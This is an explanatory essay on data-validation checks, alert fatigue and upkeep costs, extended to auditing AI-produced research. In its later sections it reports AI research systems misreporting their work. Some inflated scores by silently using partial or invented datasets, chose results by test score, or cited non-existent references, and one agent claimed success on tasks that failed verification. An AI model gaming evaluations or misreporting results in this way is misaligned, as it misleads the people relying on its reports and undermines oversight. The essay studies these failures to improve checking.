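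Keeping the share of false alarms below any limit also requires a much lower error rate per check than it might seem. If the shop has one real fault a month and wants at most half of its alerts to be false, it can have only one false alarm a month. With 100 columns checked daily for 30 days, that is one false alarm in 3,000 checks. If it wants at most a fifth of its alerts to be false, the rate must be one in 12,000. Tu and colleagues mention a possible target of 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000, which is close to this. With Meta's 20,000 columns, even that rate would produce two false alarms a day.

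People sometimes keep using tools that fall far short of such limits. Alahmadi and colleagues also surveyed 20 security staff. Fourteen agreed that their tools often raised false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The sample was small and not random. An earlier study found that security staff did not consider false positives a significant problem, but both findings can be true if analysts expect to dismiss benign triggers as part of the job.

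Staff who habitually dismiss alerts can miss a real attack. In 2013, intruders installed software on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card details. A new $1.6 million detection tool raised an alert, which the company's security centre in Bangalore passed on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The tool could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have distrusted the alert, though it is not certain that earlier false alarms were the reason.

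### Why checks need upkeep

A check can start producing false alarms even if its code hasn't changed. LinkedIn makes about 150 changes to its data pipelines every week, according to *Data Management*, which describes the company's validation tool, ValiData. The tool compares data from a changed pipeline with the data already in use and highlights the differences. After a deliberate change, some differences are intended, so someone has to know what the change was for.

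Lwakatare and colleagues worked with a team at a large telecommunications company to introduce data checks, and observed the process from the start. The team trained a model to classify returned equipment as having a hardware fault, a software fault or no fault. The researchers considered existing tools, including Google's and Amazon's, but these depended on other software that the team would have had to learn and maintain. The group built a small tool of its own instead.

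They ran it on two batches of training data, which had 620 columns in common:

| Check | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Columns outside the common set | 163 | 257 |
| Duplicates | 33.7% | 22.9% |
| Values outside the expected range | 0.0016% | 0% |
| Outliers | 0.83% | 0.09% |

The team's code created some columns from whatever patterns it found in the equipment's logs, so a new kind of log message could add a column. A strict schema check would have failed on both batches, and someone would have had to decide whether each new column was legitimate.

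The tool found many duplicates, but the data scientists still had to work out where they came from. Another part of the company collected the raw data, so the team could not correct the source.

The five practitioners who gave feedback expected the tool to save them from copying the same cleaning code between projects. One warned that if checks were hard to add or maintain, data scientists might return to improvised solutions. Another said that a slow tool would hold up every delivery of data. The researchers did not count false alarms, and two batches are too few to show whether the team kept using the tool.

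Other researchers have cited this study for more than it found. Shankar and colleagues write that, according to Lwakatare and colleagues, most engineering teams ignore data validation alerts. Lwakatare and colleagues wrote that most teams ignore validation *tools* that don't meet certain requirements, such as not delaying the teams' work, and they took this claim from a paper about a LinkedIn system. Their own project involved only one team, so it could not have shown what most teams do.

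The total work can be divided into revising checks and investigating alerts:

hours per month = um + dA

Here m is the number of checks, u is the monthly time spent revising each check, A is the number of alerts and d is the time spent investigating each alert. Suppose each of the shop's 100 checks needs an hour of revision a year and each alert takes 20 minutes to investigate. With 31 alerts a month, revision takes about 8 hours and investigation about 10, so the team spends nearly 19 hours for each real fault it finds. A threshold ten times stricter reduces investigation to a little over an hour, but revision still takes 8 hours. Teams can easily postpone revision, but unrevised checks will eventually raise more false alarms.

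Nineteen hours of upkeep may be well worth the effort. Tu and colleagues report that Google increased app installations from its store by 2 percent by fixing a single data fault. But a team can't know in advance how much harm the next fault will do, and the upkeep takes time every month.

### Whether the remedies remove the work

In *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, a review by researchers at Amazon, Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues (2021) consider the lack of automation a key reason for the slow adoption of data validation. Automation removes some of the work, but people still have to do part of it at another stage.

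Learned limits save engineers from choosing a threshold for every column, but the program needs a history without faults to learn from. Tu and colleagues assume that one exists because engineers usually check the first few runs of a new pipeline by hand. The program also can't distinguish a fault from a deliberate change. When the shop hires a sixth carrier, a learned check may raise an alert just as a handwritten one would, and someone has to confirm that the carrier is real.

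A check that updates its baseline from recent data can also stop detecting a fault that persists. Suppose a check compares each day's value with the mean and standard deviation of the previous 30 days and raises an alert beyond 3.3 standard deviations. The values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 until a fault raises them by 6, and nobody fixes it. The check raises alerts on the first two days. By the third, those two faulty values have raised the 30-day mean to 0.4 and the standard deviation to 1.8, so the value is (6 − 0.4) / 1.8 = 3.1 standard deviations away and the alerts stop, although the data is still wrong. GATE avoids this by leaving out past days on which the model is known to have failed, but someone has to record those failures.

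Grouping columns reduces the number of messages, and in the audio case it also made the cause easier to find. But GATE averages the results within a group, which can hide a fault in a single column. In a group of ten columns, the typical distance from normal is about 0.8 standard deviations. If one column moves by six standard deviations, the average rises only to about 1.3, which an alert threshold may not catch. Shankar and colleagues note that a bug typically breaks a single column. Grouping works better when a fault affects everything calculated from the same source, as the audio bug did.

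Of the three methods, judging alerts by the model's performance saves engineers the most work, because they choose a few limits for the model instead of limits for 20,000 columns. They can also ignore harmless faults. But the method works only where true labels arrive quickly, as they do for Meta's recommendations but not for bank loans.

Software companies now also offer AI that proposes checks. Sifflet's *Automate data monitoring with Sentinel AI* describes a feature that examines samples of a company's data and recommends checks for format, uniqueness, value ranges and consistency between columns. Users can apply it to up to ten datasets at once. If they accepted 20 suggestions for each, they would add 200 checks within minutes. With each check running once a day and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, these would produce about two false alarms a day.

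One of Sifflet's examples is a check that the shipping date is later than the order date. If the shop records dates without times, this check will fail for every parcel shipped on the day it was ordered. A busy engineer might well accept the check because it looks sensible, and the team would then discover the problem from the alerts. A reviewer who knows the warehouse would notice it at once and allow equal dates.

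## What these findings predict for checking AI-produced research

The studies so far deal with teams that build products. AI systems now carry out whole research projects, from proposing an idea and writing the code to running the experiments and drafting the paper. Product teams' habits may help predict which checks people will keep using once these systems produce thousands of results. This is an inference, because those studies did not look at people who check AI-written research. The habits may be similar, since research organisations in the survey by Serban and colleagues followed the practices unrelated to deployment about as often as technology companies did. Recent studies of AI research systems, and of AI that looks for errors in papers, can test parts of this inference.

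### Checking a result that nobody has seen before

Suppose the online shop has AI agents run experiments on its late-parcel model, and one agent reports that adding weather forecasts raised accuracy from 91 to 92 percent. The shop can use months of data to set a threshold for its nightly drift checks, but the agent ran its experiment only once, so nobody knows how much the accuracy normally varies. The shop also has no stored answer to compare the result with, because it would not need the experiment if it already knew whether forecasts helped. Nor can it rely on customer complaints, which may expose needless warnings but won't expose a wrong figure in the agent's paper.

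Researchers can make up for some of this. Rerunning the code shows whether it produces the reported figure. Retraining with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, shows how much the result depends on chance. If accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point across seeds, a comparison of two single runs will show a gain of at least one point 24 percent of the time, even if forecasts are useless.

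Researchers can also run a control, an experiment whose answer they already know. The shop could shuffle the records of which parcels were late, so that lateness is unrelated to an order's details. The model should then score no higher than 90 percent, which is what a program that always predicts "on time" would score. A clearly higher score suggests that the model saw the test orders during training.

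A rerun would not reveal that leak, because it repeats the mistake and gives the same inflated accuracy. A rerun can also fail when nothing is wrong. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents could reproduce 100 machine learning papers, 76 runs followed the method faithfully but missed the published figure by more than the permitted margin. The researchers could not tell whether agent errors or different seeds and hardware had caused the gap.

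### What audits of AI research systems found

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes, so that the systems could not have seen it before. In one experiment they flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels at random, so no legitimate method could score much above 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97 and 100 percent in four of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, which its papers did not always mention. It had not trained on the test data.

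In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose which result to report. They gave each system five versions of a project, ranked by their training and validation scores, then reversed the test scores so that the worst version had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst version before the change, but chose it in 49 percent of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's share rose from 1 to 10 percent. A system that picks results by test score will overstate how well its method works, just as a team does when it keeps reusing the same test data.

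In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) did a larger audit of 75 papers that five AI systems wrote about problems such as reducing the cost of cloud data transfers. They reran the code behind the papers' scores. They had no history from which to set a threshold, so they ran each evaluation five times and accepted a reported score if it was within 1 percent or three standard deviations of the rerun, whichever was larger. Five runs give only a rough estimate of normal variation. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times that estimate.

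| System | Scores confirmed by rerun | References that do not exist | Papers whose described method matches the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The auditors also built ScientistOne and designed it around the kinds of evidence the audit examines, so its first place is unsurprising. They warn against comparing The AI Scientist v2 with the other systems in the last column, because they had to adapt it to tasks it was not designed for.

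Across the five systems, 18 of 60 scores (30 percent) failed the rerun. In four of The AI Scientist v2's seven failures, the paper gave a score from a different experiment in the same project. One paper reported 25.39 when the submitted code scored 22.79. Some of AutoResearchClaw's failures happened because helper files were missing when the auditors ran the code, or because the score varied at random, so the figures reported in those papers may have been correct.

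Not every system overstates its results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined all the code and raw model calls behind two AI-written papers and found no misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims but dropped them and reported negative results. Two papers are too few to estimate how often AI systems report their results accurately.

### False alarms among 10,000 results

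People who check AI-produced research will probably develop alert fatigue too, and investigate a smaller share of flags over time if most prove wrong. This prediction would be wrong if a laboratory whose flags were right only 30 percent of the time still investigated them as thoroughly after six months as in the first week.

If a laboratory's AI systems produce 10,000 results and 5 percent are faulty, a check with 80 percent recall flags 400 of the 500 faulty results. Its false-alarm rate determines how many of the 9,500 sound results it also flags.

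| False-alarm rate | Sound results flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are right | Hours at half an hour per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 1,350 | 30% | 675 |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 81% | 248 |

Even the worse check saves a lot of work, since examining all 10,000 results at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours. But the saving is worthwhile only if people keep reading the flags. If they stop halfway through the 1,350 flags, they miss about 200 more faulty results, on top of the 100 the check never flagged. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 1 percent is also hard when each result goes through many checks, as with the shop's columns.

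In the audit by Meng and colleagues, about 30 percent of scores failed the rerun. If that share of the laboratory's results were faulty, instead of 5 percent, the check with the 10 percent false-alarm rate would flag 3,100 results, and 77 percent of those would be faulty. The laboratory's main problem would then be its 3,000 faulty results rather than the false alarms.

Researchers have measured these rates for some real checks. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of fault in the work of the two systems they studied, including some faults they had planted. They gave the model either the paper alone or the paper with the code and logs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested CrossAudit, Dong's own tool, which uses one company's model to check work that another company's model wrote. The tool checked short scientific programs, and tables of data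 in which Dong had planted faults such as mixed units. For the tables, Dong also wrote fixed rules based on the data's documentation. The next table applies the measured rates to the same 10,000 results, 5 percent of them faulty, with rounded figures.

| Check | Recall | False-alarm rate | All flags | Share right | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the paper (Luo and colleagues) | 47% | 44% | 4,440 | 5% | 2,220 |
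| Model reads paper, logs and code (Luo and colleagues) | 78% | 30% | 3,240 | 12% | 1,620 |
| Model reads scientific code once (Dong) | 62% | 20% | 2,190 | 14% | 1,100 |
| Fixed rules and model check data (Dong) | 80% | 3% | 680 | 59% | 340 |

In the first row, the flags are right about as often as random picks would be. The model in that study dates from early 2025, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites later figures from the same line of work. Access to the logs and code still made a large difference in those figures, raising accuracy from 53.7 percent with the paper alone to 81.5 percent. The corresponding figures in the original study were 51 and 74 percent.

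The rows involve different faults, so they can't be used to rank the tools. The rates also depend on how a team words the task. When Dong told the model to judge only one step of a program instead of the whole problem, recall fell from 88 to 73 percent. The share of correct programs that the model flagged at least once in eight readings also fell, from 69 to 36 percent.

On their own, the fixed rules for data caught 66 percent of the faulty tables and flagged none of the 140 sound ones. With only 140 sound tables tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2 percent, which would mean roughly 200 false alarms among 9,500 sound results.

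### Errors in papers, in 2025 and in 2026

A recall of 80 percent for errors in whole papers would have been unrealistic in early 2025. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Readers had pointed out some of these errors on PubPeer, a public comment site. The best model found 21.1 percent of the errors, and only 6.1 percent of its flags matched one. The second figure may be too low, because Son and colleagues counted every flag outside their list as false.

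*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The tool, which divides a paper into sections and has several AI agents examine them, found 26 of 29 mathematical errors from SPOT, while a single request to the underlying model found 16. These figures are not comparable with the 21.1 percent, because they cover only one type of error and a more flexible grader decided what counted as a match.

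Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested twelve AI reviewers on them (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026). The best found 81 percent of the errors in machine learning papers and 71 percent in astrophysics papers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system found 71 (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026). Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones researchers make, so it is still uncertain what share of the errors in ordinary papers AI reviewers would find.

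False alarms are harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper. Zubeldia and colleagues ran the AI reviewers on unaltered papers, then used other AI models and some automatic calculations to judge whether the flags were correct. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were false more often, at 30 percent in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

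These are shares of flags, whereas the false-alarm rate in the worked example is the share of sound results that a check flags. The difference matters because an AI reviewer can raise several flags about one paper. Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, Skepthical, raised 106 flags on 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and only three of the flags were clearly false. At seven flags per paper, 10,000 papers would produce about 70,000 flags and 35,000 hours of reading. Nearly all the flags might be defensible, but a laboratory would need to know which ones affect a paper's conclusions.

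Google's tool also provides some evidence against the prediction about false alarms. Authors could try it before submitting to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, and it reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a survey afterwards, only 56 percent of 124 STOC authors and 65 percent of 733 ICML authors said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Even so, 97 percent of the STOC group and 92 percent of the ICML group said they would use it again.

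The authors' situation was unusually favourable, though. They used the tool once, wanted to find mistakes before the referees did, and knew their papers well enough to dismiss wrong comments quickly. Satisfied authors may also have been more likely to answer the survey. If AI wrote the paper, there may be nobody who knows it well enough to spot wrong comments quickly, and someone who has to judge flags every day may lose patience sooner.

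### A new check for every experiment

Product teams have to revise their checks as data, models and staff change. A check on a finished experiment needs no upkeep because the experiment stays the same, but the next experiment may need a completely different check. For example, shuffling the records of late parcels is a good control for the shop's model, but it can't help anyone check a mathematical proof.

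Laboratories will therefore probably rely on a few general checks, such as whether references exist and whether scores can be reproduced, and will seldom write controls for a particular experiment. A random sample of AI-produced papers could prove this wrong if most included a control designed for the paper's own experiment.

General checks and the lists behind them need some upkeep too. Meng and colleagues had to leave one of their five problems out of the reruns because its score depended on the speed of the computer. All three of AutoResearchClaw's non-existent references came from one mistake in a list that comes with the system. The list had the wrong title for a real paper, and the system copied it into three papers.

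This prediction could fail if AI writes the controls itself. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, a programming agent, either a one-sentence request for a referee report or detailed instructions. On the astrophysics papers, it wrote no checking scripts and found 29 percent of the planted errors after the short request, compared with 21 scripts and 61 percent after the detailed instructions. An agent with the right instructions can evidently write checks for a paper that nobody has examined before.

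The same agent could download any cited paper from a public archive but never did, even with the detailed instructions. It found 27 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics papers, while Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers, found 47 percent. Requiring retrieval did not help on machine learning papers, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar case from 2025, in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks although none had passed verification. The problem stopped only when its developers made verification compulsory.

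### Errors that nothing contradicts

When product teams lack ground truth, they compare one piece of data with another. Checks on AI-produced research are therefore likely to catch a figure that contradicts something on record, but miss an error that is repeated consistently everywhere. This prediction would be wrong if the checks caught both kinds of error equally well.

Dong tested this with 74 faulty versions of small research results, each consisting of a program, a log of its output, a results file and a report. In 49 versions, the records disagreed, for example because the report and the log gave different values. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong value in every record. A fixed set of checks that traced each reported number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent versions and none of the 25 consistent ones.

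A language model that read the same files flagged 23 of the 25 and gave a sound reason for 21. It usually worked out the answer from the code. For example, it calculated that a value reported as 1,000 should be 1. So for small programs like these, the prediction holds for fixed checks but not for language models. The model did badly when finding the problem required comparing many rows of data. It flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which Dong shuffled the column to be predicted.

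A checker also can't compare a paper with anything its authors left out, and interviews suggest that researchers leave out a lot. For *Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices*, Mojica-Hanke, Palacio and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 influential researchers who apply machine learning to software engineering and compared their answers with 110 articles from the field.

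| Topic | Interviews | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a model's settings | 78% | 20% |
| Choosing or filtering data by quality | 42% | 3% |
| Working with unverified labels | 42% | 5% |

One interviewee described "sanity checking, manual inspection" of a little data, a quick look that seldom gets its own paragraph in a paper. The gap does not prove that the researchers who wrote the articles skipped these steps. The interview sample is small (42 percent of 14 interviews is six people), and an interviewer who goes through a project stage by stage will hear about things that researchers leave out of a paper with a page limit. But someone who has only the paper can't tell whether a check was left out or never run.

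AI reviewers also have trouble noticing omissions. In the psychology papers, every system missed the same seven of the 100 planted errors, and Litvak had created all seven by deleting something rather than inserting a mistake. One deletion, for example, removed a statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. When AI does the research, the logs may still contain the missing information, which probably explains much of the improvement that Luo and colleagues found when the model could read the logs.

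### When AI also does the checking

If AI takes over most of the checking, the predictions about false alarms and maintenance will apply much less, because they assume that people tire of reading flags and struggle to keep checks up to date. An AI system can write a check in minutes, rewrite it when the data changes, and read the 1,350th flag as carefully as the first. It is also cheap. The best system in Litvak's test cost 30 cents per paper, or about four cents for each planted error it found.

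In the worked example, a second model could read the 1,350 flags before any person did. If it kept 90 percent of the correct flags and dismissed 80 percent of the false ones, 550 flags would remain, and 65 percent of them would be correct. People would then need 275 hours to check the flags instead of 675. The laboratory would miss 40 more faulty results, which many laboratories might accept in exchange for the time saved.

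Someone still has to check whether the remaining flags are correct. The 30-cent system made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, at a total cost of three dollars, and nobody checked whether the comments that did not match a planted error were correct. If each comment took half an hour to check, all 512 would take 256 hours.

Adding more AI auditors does not necessarily resolve the problems they find. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to reanalyse published finance papers and separate agents to audit each step. The first round of audits led to corrections in 49 papers. After the last round, 108 serious findings in 69 papers were still unresolved, and 14 of them could change the estimates.

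The measured false-alarm rate can change considerably when a person reads the flags. Dong's model flagged 12 of the 74 research results that were supposed to be sound, an apparent false-alarm rate of 16 percent. Dong read all 12 flags and found that eight were right, because the test material contained mistakes. The other four, or 5 percent of the 74, were false alarms.

Ground truth that does not come from another model is also scarce. Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check the AI panel's verdicts on detected errors for only one paper. Agreement between several models is a poor substitute because, as Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity*, raters can agree perfectly about distorted evidence. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrected for chance.

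AI authors and AI checkers may also make the same mistakes. The psychology test gives a rough idea of how much checkers' blind spots overlap. The eleven systems in its ranking missed between 29 and 70 percent of the planted errors. If their misses were independent, the chance that all eleven missed a particular error would be the product of their miss rates:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × … × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

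Together they would almost certainly have found all 100 errors, but they missed seven. Using several models still helped a great deal, since the best single system missed 29. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also found only partial overlap. It compared two leading models and a pool of cheaper ones. Of the errors that at least one of the three caught, about 32 percent were caught by all three.

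Shared preferences could matter more than shared blind spots when the fault lies in an experiment's design. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published papers and weakened each with a small change. They asked models which version was sounder, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the original in both orders. The best models succeeded on 78 to 79 percent of 1,858 pairs, while guessing would give 25 percent. Human validators estimated that only 86 percent of the pairs were valid, so some of the apparent mistakes may come from invalid pairs.

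When the models chose the flawed design, the reason they gave was sometimes that it was more specific or closer to common practice. An AI system with the same preferences might well propose such a design, and a similar system might then approve it. Ebadian and colleagues did not test this, because their models judged designs from human-written papers.

Dong came closer by having the model that wrote the scientific programs also check them. It flagged 26 percent of the faulty programs over eight readings, compared with 73 percent for another company's model. It also flagged fewer of the correct programs, 18 percent compared with 36 percent. But the two models differed in ability and settings, so shared mistakes may not explain the gap. On the data tables, the model that wrote the programs was much stricter than the other, flagging 67 of 140 sound tables compared with four.

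A laboratory could measure how often its checkers miss the same faults by planting faults in AI-produced results, including deleted information and poor designs, and counting those that every checker misses. It would know the right answer for each planted fault, which it can't know for a new result. The count would leave out any kind of fault that nobody thought to plant.
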